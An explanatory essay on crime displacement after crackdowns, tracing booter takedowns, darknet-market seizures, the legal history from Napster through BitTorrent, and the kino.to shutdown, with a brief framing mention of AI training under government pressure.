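# Do Crackdowns Make Banned Activity More Decentralized? Napster, Silk Road, Crypto and AI Training

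## What displacement means and how it is measured

Criminologists call it displacement when illegal activity moves after enforcement instead of stopping. For example, a burglar might go to the next street when police patrol the first one, or customers of a closed website might switch to another. *Defining Displacement*, part of a Center for Problem-Oriented Policing guide for American police departments, defines it as the relocation of crime from one place, time, target, offense or tactic to another because of an effort to prevent it.

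Many banned or restricted online activities grew up around one central service, so displacement online can mean a move to a decentralized form. An activity is centralized if removing a single operator would stop it, and decentralized if many participants run it and removing any one of them would not. People who doubt the value of shutting down central services often predict that the activity will come back decentralized and harder for authorities to reach. They have predicted this for music sharing after Napster and for drug sales after Silk Road, the first large drug market on the anonymous part of the web. The prediction also bears on artificial intelligence. If governments put pressure on the companies and computing clusters that train the most capable models, developers might quit or spread training over hardware that many different parties own.

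### Four outcomes of a crackdown

After a crackdown on a central service, people can quit, move to a similar service, scatter among several services, or rebuild the activity in a decentralized form. The similar service is often the old one under a new name. Scattering among several services, each with its own operator, is called fragmentation. Most crackdowns produce a mixture of these responses.

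Booters are an example of such a mixture. A booter is a website that rents out denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim with traffic to knock it offline, for a few dollars a month. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized the domains of the 48 largest booters, about half of those then in operation. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that 23 never came back. The other 25 reopened under new domains, half of them within 19 hours, but the new domains drew 80–90% less traffic than the old ones. Attacks worldwide fell by 20–40% and recovered after about six weeks. Small new booters drove the recovery, and none of them captured much of the market. In May 2023 police seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time. All 11 returned, typically within two days, and attack volumes barely changed.

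The campaign led some operators to quit and others to reopen, and it left the trade more fragmented. It did not decentralize the trade in the strict sense, because every successor that Vu and colleagues describe was another website with someone running it.

Writers on enforcement tend to use one phrase, the "hydra effect", for every response to a crackdown except quitting. It refers to the monster in Greek myth that grew two heads for each one cut off. TorrentFreak's *After MPA Chopped Off PrimeWire's Head, HydraWire.tv Grew Back* (2022) used it for the replacement of one site by another. Somebody registered HydraWire.tv one day after a court ordered the streaming site PrimeWire to shut down, and the film studios' trade association concluded that the same people were behind both. TorrentFreak's *Shutting Down Pirate Sites is Ineffective, European Commission Finds* (2015) used the phrase for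 fragmentation, in which several smaller sites replaced the German streaming site kino.to and together drew roughly as many visitors. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) also described fragmentation, comparing the blocking of a single site to cutting off one head and getting "a more diffuse network of piracy sites". Knowledge at Wharton's *Napster or Not, Online Sharing Will Thrive*, published a week after a judge ruled against Napster, used the image for a change of design. It expected the new heads to be Gnutella and Freenet, file-sharing programs that had no company at the center.

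These results differ greatly for enforcement. Repeating the original legal action still works against a renamed site, and the studios did this when they asked the court to add HydraWire's address to the existing injunction. Fragmentation makes enforcement harder because closing any one site removes little, so the authorities have to go after many operators at about the same time. Each of those operators can still lose a server or go to jail. Decentralization leaves no central operator to target. Townley (2000), in *Napster Users Flee*, pointed out that Gnutella and Freenet had no company to sue and no main site to close, which left only the individual users, and that pursuing them one by one would be prohibitively expensive. A report that banned activity returned after a crackdown is therefore weak evidence about decentralization until we know whether the activity moved to a renamed site,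 split among many operators, or continued without a central operator.

### Types of displacement, and how common they are

Criminologists classify displacement by what the offender changes: the place, time, target, offense or method. A drug dealer may move to another place. A pickpocket may wait for the police patrol to end, or switch from students to the elderly because of a campaign on university campuses (both examples come from the European crime-prevention network EUCPN (2022)). A robber may switch to petty theft. When PayPal closed the accounts of booters in 2017, their operators continued the same offense but started taking cryptocurrency.

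Moving from a central service to a decentralized one is mostly a change of method, which some writers on online crime would not call displacement. The 2019 paper *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime*, for example, uses "displacement" only for crime that moves elsewhere, and "adaption" for criminals changing their operations to get past an intervention. Criminologists more commonly use "displacement" for both.

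Lists of displacement types often include a sixth, a change of offender, as when police arrest one dealer and a newcomer takes over the corner. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing regards this as replacement, since nobody has moved. The distinction matters for the booters. If newcomers opened the small sites that brought attack volumes back up, the takedown may have permanently deterred the people it hit without reducing the number of attacks for long.

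Displacement is "benign" when the relocated crime does less harm than the original, for instance when 100 offenses disappear from one area and 50 appear in the next. It is "malign" when the relocated crime is more serious, more frequent or falls on more vulnerable people.

The opposite of displacement is diffusion of benefits, in which enforcement also reduces activity that it did not target. Offenders may not know how far the crackdown reaches and overestimate their risk, or they may decide that the remaining opportunities are no longer worth the trouble. After an intensive police crackdown on street drug and prostitution markets in Jersey City, researchers found improvements in the surrounding areas as well. The booter campaign had a small effect of this kind when a major directory of booters, which police had not seized, closed voluntarily after the December raids.

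How often does each happen? The usual reference is Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*. They reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, meaning measures such as locks, redesigned buildings or identity checks that make a particular crime harder or riskier to commit. Many of the evaluations looked for several types of side effect, so the unit of counting is the single examination. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* gives the breakdown:

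| What offenders might change | Examinations | Displacement observed | Diffusion observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Offense | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

Displacement turned up in about a quarter of examinations, and diffusion of benefits just as often. In 13 studies with enough data to compare amounts, less crime moved to nearby areas, on average, than was prevented. Complete displacement is rare. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 49* describes one of the few documented cases. Britain required steering-column locks in new cars from 1970, and new cars fell from 20.9% of all stolen cars in 1969 to 5.1% in 1973. Total car theft stayed roughly constant because thieves turned to older cars without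 the locks.

These figures are good evidence against the belief that crime always moves nearby, but they are a much weaker guide to what happens when a government closes an online service. This is partly because the even balance between displacement and diffusion depends on the results for place. Without that row, displacement appears in 84 of the remaining 300 examinations (28%) and diffusion in 52 (17%). Changes of method, the type of displacement closest to decentralization, account for only 49 examinations.

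The review also left out studies of targeted police tactics, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, so its rates apply better to measures such as locks and lighting than to raids. The same appendix warns that many of the evaluations had designs too weak to support confident conclusions. Reviews of policing have nevertheless produced similar findings. Of five studies of concentrated patrols in crime hot spots that looked for side effects, none found substantial immediate displacement into surrounding areas, and four found possible diffusion of benefits. Telep and colleagues, in *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, reached a similar result for interventions over larger areas, but all of this evidence comes from streets and neighborhoods.

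Offline, offenders prefer places and techniques they already know, and displacement becomes less likely as the alternative gets farther away. Online, the alternative may be one search away. Vu and colleagues logged 653,107 internet addresses that visited the seized booters, and a quarter of them visited more than one. Movement between similar websites is probably more common than movement between neighborhoods. Moving to a decentralized system can be harder, because users may have to learn unfamiliar software and do without the conveniences that a central operator provided.

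### What a good measurement needs

A study of displacement needs a baseline for what would have happened without the crackdown. The FBI's booter raids took place in mid-December, and denial-of-service attacks often dip around Christmas anyway, so comparing November with January would have counted any seasonal dip as an effect of the raids. Vu and colleagues modeled two years of weekly attack counts, with terms for trend and season, and checked the result against Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. Two of their four datasets showed a significant drop that year too, so they treat the measured fall after the raids as an upper bound on the raids' effect.

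Researchers have to follow the same people to learn who moved, because a baseline for total activity cannot show this. After police closed a street-corner marijuana market in Newport News, Virginia, critics claimed that they had merely displaced it, and pointed to a drug market elsewhere in the city. Researchers found that the other market sold heroin, was much smaller, and had none of the former marijuana dealers in it. Counts of drug dealing by neighborhood could easily have supported the critics.

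It is also hard to find a comparison group when a crackdown affects everyone at once. Danaher and colleagues faced this problem when studying court orders that blocked piracy sites for nearly all British internet users, so they compared people by their earlier habits. Any effect of the blocks should be largest among people who had used the blocked sites heavily, because they lost the most access. Researchers can also create a market themselves. *How to Disrupt a Market* (2026) reports an online experiment in which partial disruption of deliveries made trade less efficient and reduced sellers' earnings. Such experiments give cleaner comparisons but are less realistic, because participants don't risk arrest.

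Finally, the study has to run long enough. If Vu and colleagues had stopped at the end of January 2023, they would have reported a large fall in attacks and missed the rebound. Danaher and colleagues could observe only three months after each round of blocking, and they acknowledge that the effects may have faded later. A few weeks is especially inadequate for detecting decentralization, because somebody has to build the new system before anyone can move to it.

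Even a study that meets all these conditions can miss activity that has moved to a country without usable records or to an offense that victims seldom report. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing concedes that published rates may undercount displacement for this reason. The problem is probably worse for decentralized systems, which have no central server whose logs investigators can seize.

*The Network of Online Stolen Data Markets*, by Ouellet, Maimon and colleagues, shows both what following individuals can achieve and how hard it is to meet the other conditions. The team studied darknet markets, which are trading websites reached through anonymity software, where sellers offered stolen data such as credit card numbers and forged documents. Between November 2020 and February 2021, the researchers copied the listings of 17 markets every week and recorded 979 seller names. Sellers can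 be traced across markets because they tend to keep the same name, to which their reputation is attached. On 11 January 2021, European police seized DarkMarket, one of the largest darknet markets.

Ouellet and colleagues mapped sellers' moves among 17 markets in the month before the seizure and the month after. They linked market A to market B if at least one seller who had listed goods on A then began listing on B. Of the 272 possible links, 95 (35%) existed before the seizure and 122 (45%) after. Arriving sellers also became less concentrated in a few markets. In both periods, sellers were more likely to move between two markets if others had made the same move the month before, even after controlling for market size and price changes. The researchers had expected sellers to follow each other more after the seizure, but found no sign of this.

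So the sellers followed established routes to markets that already existed. In the terms used above, this looks like movement to similar services with some fragmentation. Each market was a website with an operator, and police could have seized it in the same way.

The study cannot establish how much of the change the seizure caused. It covers one event and has no comparison group, so a general trend toward selling on more markets would produce the same result. The baseline is also weak, because another large site, Empire, had closed the previous August, and the researchers' software failed to copy DarkMarket fully in the three weeks before it shut down. The second network still includes DarkMarket as a point of departure, and sellers leaving it probably account for some of the 27 extra ties.

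The definition of a tie creates another problem. A seller who abandons A for B counts the same as one who stays on A and opens a second shop on B, although only the first has been displaced in the ordinary sense. Sellers who quit leave no tie at all, so the study provides information about where sellers went but almost none about how many quit, which is what a reader would most want to know.

### Who quits and who moves

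The same crackdown can make one person quit and another move, and a simple calculation helps explain why. Suppose it costs an operator 10 a year to run a service centrally and 25 to run it in a decentralized form, which is slower and more awkward. A shutdown costs 100. The decentralized form is hard to attack and has only a 2% chance of being shut down in a given year, so its expected cost is 25 + 2 = 27. If *p* is the chance that the authorities shut down the central version, its expected cost is 10 + 100*p*. The two expected costs are equal when *p* is 17%.

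The table compares two hypothetical operators, one who values the activity at 40 a year and one who values it at 20. It shows what each can expect to gain, after costs, as the risk to central services rises.

| Risk to the central form | Values it at 40: central / decentralized | Choice | Values it at 20: central / decentralized | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 / 13 | stays central | 5 / −7 | stays central |
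| 12% | 18 / 13 | stays central | −2 / −7 | quits |
| 20% | 10 / 13 | decentralizes | −10 / −7 | quits |

The operator with 20 at stake quits once the risk passes 10% and never decentralizes, because decentralizing costs 27, more than the activity is worth. The operator with 40 at stake tolerates the risk until it passes 17%, then decentralizes. A crackdown that raises the risk above 17% therefore deters the first operator and displaces the second.

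Suppose 70 of 100 operators value the activity at 20 and the other 30 value it at 40. If the risk rises from 5% to 20%, the 70 quit and the 30 decentralize. The crackdown has made the activity more decentralized, since every surviving operator now runs without a center, but it has also eliminated 70% of the operators. Someone who studies only the survivors will see the displacement but overlook the 70 operators who were deterred.

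According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, career criminals are more likely to move after a crackdown, and opportunists are more likely to stop. When police and street closures broke up a street prostitution market in London, many of the women left the trade altogether because they had done it for easy money and were not committed to it. Vu and colleagues suggest that the first wave of booter seizures may likewise have driven out the weakly committed operators, which would help explain why every booter seized in the second wave came back.

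Operators are unlikely to decentralize when a shutdown costs them little. If a shutdown costs 5 instead of 100, the central form costs at most 15 even when a shutdown is certain, while the decentralized form still costs slightly more than 25. The operator does better to reopen under a new name as often as necessary. A booter operator who has lost a domain name but has not been arrested is in roughly this position.

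Cheaper technology has the opposite effect. If better software cuts the running cost of the decentralized form from 25 to 15, its expected cost falls to 17. The operator who values the activity at 20 used to quit at a risk of 10%, but now decentralizes once the risk passes 7%.

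## From Napster to BitTorrent: how court rulings shaped file sharing, 1999 to 2012

File sharing became more decentralized while record companies and film studios spent a decade suing the businesses behind it. Giblin recounts in *Physical World Assumptions and Software World Realities* (2012) that the copyright owners eventually won every major case against the makers of file-sharing programs, yet more of these programs were available in 2007 than ever before.

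A file-sharing system has to move copies from one person to another and keep an index so that people can find them. It needs both, so a lawsuit that shuts down either one stops the whole system. Copyright owners therefore tended to sue whoever ran the most centralized part, according to Klumpp (2012) in *File Sharing, Network Architecture, and Copyright Enforcement*. The table lists the main designs in rough order of appearance.

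| Design | Who held the index | Who held the files | Weakness that the next design removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites hosting music (by 1997) | Site owner | Site owner | The owner distributed the copies |
| Link-only sites (late 1990s) | Site owner | Other people's servers | Links kept breaking |
| Napster (1999) | One company | Users | One company controlled the whole index |
| OpenNap (1999) | Many independent servers | Users | Every server had an operator and an internet provider |
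| Gnutella (2000) | Nobody; each computer answered for its own files | Users | Searches overloaded the network |
| FastTrack, used by Kazaa (2000) | "Supernodes", the faster users' computers | Users | A company supplied the search program and profited from it |
| BitTorrent with trackers (2001) | Independent websites and tracking servers | Users | Police could seize the servers |
| BitTorrent with magnet links and distributed hash tables (in wide use from about 2009) | Websites for search, users for the rest | Users | Search sites remain exposed |

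Broken links and overloaded searches were practical problems, so the lawsuits cannot explain the whole sequence.

### From hosted songs to Napster

In 1997 David Weekly put MP3s, song files compressed to about a twelfth of their original size, on a personal website at Stanford. The university noticed that the site accounted for 80% of the campus's outgoing traffic, and Weekly took it down at the request of the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the record labels' trade group. Dozens of other hosts did the same. John Backus, who writes about peer-to-peer software and blockchains, tells Weekly's story in *Resistant protocols*.

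Link-only sites such as MP3Board kept an index of links to songs on other people's servers. When one of those servers disappeared, the site's owner could replace the link. Linking to songs rather than hosting them gave the owner a better legal argument, but the RIAA still sued MP3Board, arguing that its owners knew they were linking to pages that openly advertised pirated songs.

Shawn Fanning wrote Napster because so many of these links were dead. When a user logged on, the program sent the names of the user's MP3 files to the company's servers, which added them to a directory of all the files available at that moment. The servers matched each search against the file names. When the user picked a song, the servers supplied the internet address of a computer that had it, and the user's computer downloaded the song directly from there. No song passed through Napster's servers, and this kept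 the company's costs low.

Estimates of Napster's size depend on the measure used. Backus gives 80 million users at the peak, which is probably a count of registered accounts. According to ClickZ's *Napster Users Fan Out in Search of File-Swapping Apps*, the audience-measurement firm Jupiter Media Metrix estimated that 26.4 million people used the program at home in February 2001 in the 13 countries it had figures for. The highest number logged on at once was 1.57 million.

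### What the Napster ruling decided

The labels sued Napster at the end of 1999. In July 2000 a judge ordered the company to stop helping its users trade the labels' music, and in February 2001 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, upheld most of that decision. Napster had not copied any songs itself, so the case turned on when a company is liable for copying by its users. The Ninth Circuit's *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001) applied two tests:

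- A company is liable for contributory infringement if it knows of the infringement and materially contributes to it.
- It is liable for vicarious infringement if it has the right and ability to supervise the infringing activity and a direct financial interest in it.

The court found that Napster would probably lose on both. The RIAA had notified the company of more than 12,000 infringing files, and its co-founder Sean Parker had acknowledged in a document that users were "exchanging pirated music". Napster's servers and software made the copying easy. The company also had control, since it could search its index and close any account. It stood to profit from the infringement because its future revenue depended on attracting more users, and the free music attracted them.

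The opinion also limited liability. The operator of a computer system was liable for contributory infringement only if it had specific information about infringing material, not merely because people could use the system to infringe. Vicarious liability depended on an ability to supervise. Giblin, using a term from an earlier legal article, describes the result as a "roadmap" for avoiding liability. A developer who kept no index and gave up control of the network could offer the same music and hope to avoid both kinds of liability.

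Napster's control of the index mattered in practice too. In March 2001 Napster began blocking 135,000 songs on an RIAA list, and the average number of songs each user offered fell immediately from 172 to 71, according to Internet News' *Napster Use Plummets* (2001). But the company never managed to comply fully with the revised court order, and it shut down its servers that July.

American law has since become more lenient on one of these points. In March 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Cox v. Sony*, a case about an internet provider whose subscribers had downloaded music illegally. The Court held that a company is contributorily liable only if it induced infringement or provided a service tailored to it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). Knowingly providing material help, the basis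 of the contributory ruling against Napster, is no longer enough. The Court did not review the test for vicarious liability, so a company in Napster's position could still be liable if it profited from infringement it could control.

### OpenNap: a successor that takedowns suppressed

By 1999, programmers had worked out how Napster's software communicated and had written a free version of its server, called OpenNap. Anyone could run an OpenNap server, and a program called Napigator let people connect their existing Napster software to one. File sharing through OpenNap didn't depend on a single company, but somebody still had to run each server and pay for its internet connection.

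In the week of 19 February 2001, the RIAA sent about 60 legal notices to companies that provided internet service to Napster-like servers, according to Hits Daily Double's *RIAA Targets Napster Clones*. By late April, more than 75% of OpenNap servers had gone. The number of people using the network at once fell from 100,000 in late March to under 50,000 a month later. The Irish Times' *Huge fall in 'OpenNap' popularity* reported both figures from the network-tracking firm Clip2. Backus estimates that OpenNap lost 80% of its users in less than six months. Klumpp describes further threats against server operators in 2002, after which OpenNap was marginal.

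The copyright owners could therefore cheaply suppress a partly decentralized successor. OpenNap had only split the index among separate servers, and a letter could be enough to shut down any one of them.

The takedowns may not account for the whole 80%, because a more attractive network was growing at the same time. The programs Kazaa, Morpheus and Grokster shared the FastTrack network, which grew from 225,000 simultaneous users in June 2001 to 425,000 in July, according to The Irish Times' *Online music fans find Napster alternatives*. Some OpenNap users probably switched to it and would have done so without any takedowns.

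Relying on independent index servers did not always cause a network to fail. eDonkey, which Jed McCaleb developed in 2000, also relied on them, and it remained in use into the late 2000s even though a Belgian court had its most popular server shut down in 2006. eDonkey could download one file in pieces from several people at once, which made it good for films and gave its users a reason to stay that OpenNap's users lacked.

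### Gnutella and Kazaa: search without a central index

Justin Frankel and Tom Pepper wrote Gnutella in two weeks in early 2000 while working for a subsidiary of AOL. AOL was merging with Time Warner, which owned a record company, and quickly withdrew the program. Thousands of people had already downloaded it, and within days other programmers released software that worked the same way.

Gnutella has no index. A computer sends each search to the computers it is connected to, which check their own files and pass the search on to others. This leaves no server to shut down, but the network has to carry an enormous number of messages. Suppose every user searches 10 times an hour and every search reaches every computer. Each computer then has to handle 10,000 searches an hour if there are 1,000 users, and a million if there are 100,000. Total traffic grows with the square of the number of users.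 Napster's search traffic grew only in proportion to its users, and the company could add servers to handle it. Real Gnutella searches reached only part of the network, which reduced the load but caused them to miss files.

The network eventually collapsed under its traffic and stayed down for more than a month. *Much Ado About Napster* (Black, 2000) warned that the program came without instructions and was much less reliable than Napster. In December 2001, five months after Napster shut down, Gnutella averaged only 19,000 users at a time. A fully decentralized alternative had been available throughout the Napster litigation, but very few of Napster's users had settled on it.

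The entrepreneurs Niklas Zennström and Janus Friis hired programmers to build FastTrack, a network centralized enough to work well but not enough to make its owners liable. *When Code Isn't Law* (Wu, 2003) described this as a balance between "suability and scalability". The software automatically turned users with fast connections into supernodes, which indexed the files of the ordinary users connected to them and exchanged searches with each other. According to figures that idobi reported, the network had 1.3 million simultaneous users by October 2001, which was close to Napster's peak.

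FastTrack was less decentralized than its promoters claimed, because whoever controlled the software updates could exclude most of its users. In February 2002 everyone using Morpheus, about 60% of the network, lost access, as Techdirt's *Morpheus Users Locked Out* (2002) reported. The promoters had said for months that nobody could shut users out. StreamCast, the company behind Morpheus, had withheld $60,000 in licence fees from FastTrack's owner, which had not given StreamCast the latest version of the software.

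StreamCast responded by moving Morpheus to Gnutella. Gnutella's average had risen to about 91,000 users at a time since December, and over one weekend it jumped to 353,000. StreamCast's chief executive said the switch "had nothing to do with the lawsuit" that the labels had by then filed against the company, according to *Morpheus users move to Gnutella Web music network*, a news report from March 2002. The chief executive had an obvious reason to say so, but the dispute over fees is enough to explain this large move to a more decentralized network.

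### How the courts caught up

Some developers tried to pass the Napster tests without decentralizing much. Aimster worked largely like Napster but encrypted what users sent each other, so its creator argued that the company could not know what they were sharing. In 2003 another federal appeals court called this willful blindness and ruled that it counted as knowledge.

Services with decentralized search did better in two cases. In March 2002, a Dutch appeals court cleared Kazaa's original owner, overturning a ruling from the previous November, according to Pinsent Masons' *File sharing after Napster*. In 2004, the Ninth Circuit ruled for Grokster and StreamCast, finding that they had no specific knowledge of infringement when they could have acted on it and could not supervise their users.

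The Supreme Court unanimously reversed this decision in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). It adopted the inducement test, under which anyone who distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the resulting infringement, whatever lawful uses the product has. The Court relied on three kinds of evidence: the companies had courted Napster's former users, had made no attempt to filter copyrighted files, and earned more from advertising as use of the software grew. StreamCast had set up an OpenNap network to collect the email addresses of potential customers, and one of its executives wrote of being ready to "capture the flood" of users when Napster closed.

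The inducement test made a network's design much less important. A company with no index, no knowledge of particular files and no ability to supervise users could still be held liable if its advertisements and emails showed that it had encouraged infringement. The Court did not outlaw decentralized software, and a developer who had never encouraged infringement faced much less legal risk.

An Australian court reached a similar result for Kazaa in 2005 on different grounds. It found that Kazaa's owners could have limited infringement without a central server but had not used the measures available to them. LimeWire, a popular Gnutella program, had a filter from May 2006 that could recognize copyrighted files, but its makers left it off by default. A United States court counted this against them and in 2010 ordered them to disable the program remotely. They later agreed to pay $105 million.

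The order against LimeWire revealed the same dependence on a company as the Morpheus lockout. Gnutella had no central server, but a company could still switch off many of the programs that people used to reach it. Klumpp notes that the order did not affect everyone, because some people kept older versions without the remote switch and others used a copy made by outside programmers. The cost of litigation was enough to bring down StreamCast. It went bankrupt in 2008, while a judge was still considering what filters to require, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Morpheus throws in the towel* (2008).

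### BitTorrent, and why search stayed central

Bram Cohen developed BitTorrent in 2001 to make large downloads faster. A user gets a small "torrent" file from a website. The torrent file describes how the full file divides into fragments and gives the address of a tracker, a server that lists the computers sharing them. The user's program then downloads fragments from many of those computers at once while uploading the ones it already has. Popular files download faster because every downloader is also a source.

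BitTorrent had no built-in search, so developers of BitTorrent programs could describe them as tools for moving files. Cohen condemned infringement and gave the software away, and the studios never pursued his company as they had pursued Napster. BitTorrent was in one respect more centralized than Kazaa, because it relied on websites and trackers for tasks that Kazaa users' computers handled among themselves. But it was harder to attack, because the search sites' operators were legally separate from the software's developers.

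BitTorrent's design also weakened lawsuits against individual users. The RIAA began filing these in 2003, and the share of online Americans who said they downloaded music halved, according to Pew Research Center's *Sharp decline in music file swappers*. Klumpp uses a simple model to show why such suits worked better against some networks than others. Let *V* be what a download is worth to a user and *r* the expected cost of being sued for sharing. On Gnutella or FastTrack, people can download without sharing and get *V* instead of *V* − *r*. Any risk above zero is therefore a reason to stop sharing, and if enough people stop, nothing is left to download. BitTorrent users have to share while they download, so they must choose between *V* − *r* and nothing, and the risk deters them only if *r* is greater than *V*. If a film is worth $5 to someone and a lawsuit would cost them $4,000, more than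 one download in 800 would have to end in a lawsuit to deter them.

Cohen's system required uploading because it made downloads faster and more reliable. The legal advantage was a side effect.

Copyright owners then targeted the search sites and trackers, and hundreds closed under threat of lawsuits. The largest, a Swedish site called The Pirate Bay, did not close. Police confiscated its servers in May 2006, but it returned within days, and publicity from the raid more than doubled its registered users. In April 2009 a Stockholm court sentenced four people associated with the site to a year in prison each, but an appeals court later reduced the sentences.

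In 2009 The Pirate Bay closed its tracker because users' computers could now do the tracker's job. They use a distributed hash table, a directory split among the computers. The site later replaced its torrent files with magnet links, which contain little more than an identifier computed from the torrent's contents. A user's program looks up the identifier in the table, gets the addresses of computers that have the file, and downloads from them the description that the torrent file used to provide. Connected computers also exchange the addresses of other computers, a method called peer exchange.

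By 2012, developers of a few BitTorrent programs had experimented with shared indexes, but users still depended largely on websites like The Pirate Bay for search. A distributed hash table can find the entry for an exact identifier, but it cannot find every film with "Titanic" in its name. Gnutella could do that only by passing the query from computer to computer. Backus calls this kind of search an unsolved problem in distributed computing.

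Those sites were centralized in that they had operators whom a court could imprison. Backus attributes The Pirate Bay's survival largely to its founders' activism. They were willing to go to jail, and they published archives of the site's torrents that others could use to rebuild the index. Magnet links also helped by making the index less valuable to seize.

### Did the lawsuits cause the new designs?

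Backus argues that technologies decentralize when the law forbids a centralized version that people want, and then only as far as they must to survive. Further decentralization is a handicap because it makes software slower and harder to use. On this account, people first find informal workarounds, which software later automates. Link-only sites foreshadowed Napster, and OpenNap's scattered servers foreshadowed Kazaa's supernodes.

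This fits the dates poorly as an explanation of where the designs came from. OpenNap, Gnutella and FastTrack all existed before Napster closed in July 2001. Giblin dates Kazaa's release to July 2000, which puts it, like Gnutella, at least six months before the appeals court's "roadmap". OpenNap is also a doubtful model for Kazaa, because although OpenNap's software existed first, the rush of users to it that Backus describes came after Kazaa was available.

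The lawsuit may still have influenced designers before any court had ruled. According to Giblin, Gnutella's developers and FastTrack's founders both wanted to remove the features that made Napster liable, so the expectation of legal trouble probably shaped those two designs. But Fanning gave copyright law no thought when writing Napster, and Cohen designed BitTorrent to speed up downloads. Moving files directly between users saves money on servers even when there is no legal threat, which is why universities and companies also use the method. Backus's claim that decentralization is used only where the law forces it is therefore too strong for file transfer, though it fits the index much better.

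There is a stronger case that lawsuits selected among existing designs. Eric Scheirer, an analyst at Forrester Research, in 2001 called this "almost an explicitly Darwinian process", in which lawsuits shut down the vulnerable networks and left the others room to grow. The Dallas Observer's *Industrial Evolution*, which quoted Scheirer, also reported that users of the newer networks traded about 3 billion songs in August 2001, more than Napster's peak of 2.79 billion in February. ClickZ's *Net Users Finding P2P Music Alternatives* reported that the number of US home users of Napster's rivals rose from 1.2 million in March to 6.9 million in August.

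European figures were less dramatic. Daily Research News (2001) reported that 12 services reached 16% of Europe's online audience in February 2001, while 17 services reached only 7.6% in August. Many Europeans had apparently stopped using these services, at least for a while, and the rest had spread out across more of them.

Lawsuits and fake files both affected which networks survived. Copyright owners hired a company called Overpeer, which flooded FastTrack with fake songs. FastTrack's method of checking files was too weak to detect them, and by 2005 the network was nearly unusable. Many of its users moved to Gnutella and BitTorrent, which had better checks. Because FastTrack declined around the time of the *Grokster* and Australian rulings, it is hard to say how much of the decline was due to the courts.

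Giblin thinks the law did more to produce new programs. Copyright law had long rested on the assumption that mass distribution required expensive equipment, and therefore a business that could be sued out of existence. But a file-sharing program requires mainly a programmer's time, so ruining one developer does little to stop the next. Giblin argues that the *Grokster* ruling even led to an explosion of new programs, and cites the open-source site SourceForge, where the number of file-sharing projects rose from 2,180 in October 2007 to 3,502 in December 2008. These counts are weak evidence because both come from more than two years after the ruling, and Giblin doesn't compare them with counts for other kinds of software, which may have been growing just as fast.

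The best evidence that legal pressure produced decentralization comes from The Pirate Bay, late in this period. The site gave up its tracker in the same year as the convictions, and its torrent files later. The operators' motives were mixed, though, because they also promised users greater speed and stability.

Backus's claim about what people choose to use is better supported. Freenet, another early program with no central server, went further than Kazaa or BitTorrent in hiding who held which files, but it never attracted a comparable audience. The claim that the winners had the minimum decentralization needed to survive is partly circular, since the only measure of that minimum is which systems survived. eDonkey also lasted for years with roughly the same design as OpenNap, which had failed. But the general preference for convenience is clear, and it could also favor centralization. By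 the late 2000s, many file sharers had gone back to central hosting services such as Megaupload, which were usually faster and more reliable than anything users could run among themselves.

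## Megaupload, kino.to and blocked websites: did takedowns reduce piracy?

Megaupload was a cyberlocker, a company that stores customers' files on its own servers. A customer uploads a file and gets a web link to share with anyone. People usually found pirated films through separate linking sites, which sorted the links by title, added ratings and made them searchable. Companies now held the files as well as the index, so this kind of piracy was more centralized than Napster had been.

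Streaming was also easier than BitTorrent. A viewer could click a link and watch a film without installing a file-sharing program or waiting for the whole file to download. Viewers also uploaded nothing, and uploading was what had exposed file sharers to lawsuits. The sites earned money from advertising and from selling faster downloads, and some cyberlockers paid people who uploaded popular files. *Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) cites a 2011 survey of Germans who used unlicensed film and television services, in which 80% relied mainly on cyberlockers and streaming sites and only 2% on BitTorrent.

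Megaupload was convenient, but it was also an obvious target. *Gone in 60 Seconds* (Danaher and Smith, 2014) reports that it was at one point the 13th most visited site on the internet and accounted for 4% of the world's traffic.

### kino.to: most of the audience moved to similar sites

The German linking site kino.to offered about 1.3 million links to films and television episodes. More than 99% of these links led to cyberlockers that kino.to did not own. Police seized the site without warning on 8 June 2011, and courts later sent six of its managers to prison.

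Aguiar and colleagues obtained the 2011 browsing records of 5,000 people in each of Germany, France, Italy and Britain. Almost nobody outside Germany had visited kino.to, so the other three countries provided a baseline for what Germans would have done without the raid. About 17% of the Germans had used the site. Their visits to piracy sites fell by 27% relative to the baseline, and the fall was steepest in the first five weeks. Kino.to had held 79% of the German market, so the fall would have been much larger if its users had not switched to other piracy sites.

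The study's headline figure, a 4.5% reduction in German piracy, is the average of the proportional changes for all 5,000 Germans in its sample. Most of them had never visited kino.to, and many used no piracy site at all. Total visits therefore probably fell by more than 4.5% at first, but had almost recovered by the end of the year.

The researchers found no general increase in visits to cinema websites, licensed video services or Amazon's DVD pages, but they found a 2.6% rise in visits to cinema websites among people who had used kino.to and no other piracy site. People who already knew another piracy site turned to that site more readily.

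News coverage may also have drawn new users to piracy sites. Among Germans who had never visited kino.to, those who read an article about the shutdown increased their visits to piracy sites by about 35%. The increase came mainly from articles that named alternative sites or said that viewers faced no legal risk. Only 100 people were in this group, though. People already curious about free films are also more likely to click on such an article, so the coverage may not have caused the whole increase.

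The raid left the market much more fragmented. Within a month, the rival site movie2k.to went from about 10% of visits to 55%. Then a new site, kinoX.to, opened and immediately took 20%. By the eighth week, these two sites each had about a third of the market, and 17 smaller sites shared the rest. Market concentration, measured as the sum of the squared percentage shares (10,000 for a monopoly), was about 6,500 before the raid, fell to about 2,000 after kinoX.to opened, and rose to about 3,000 by December. That rise could have been the start of re-centralization, but the data end in December.

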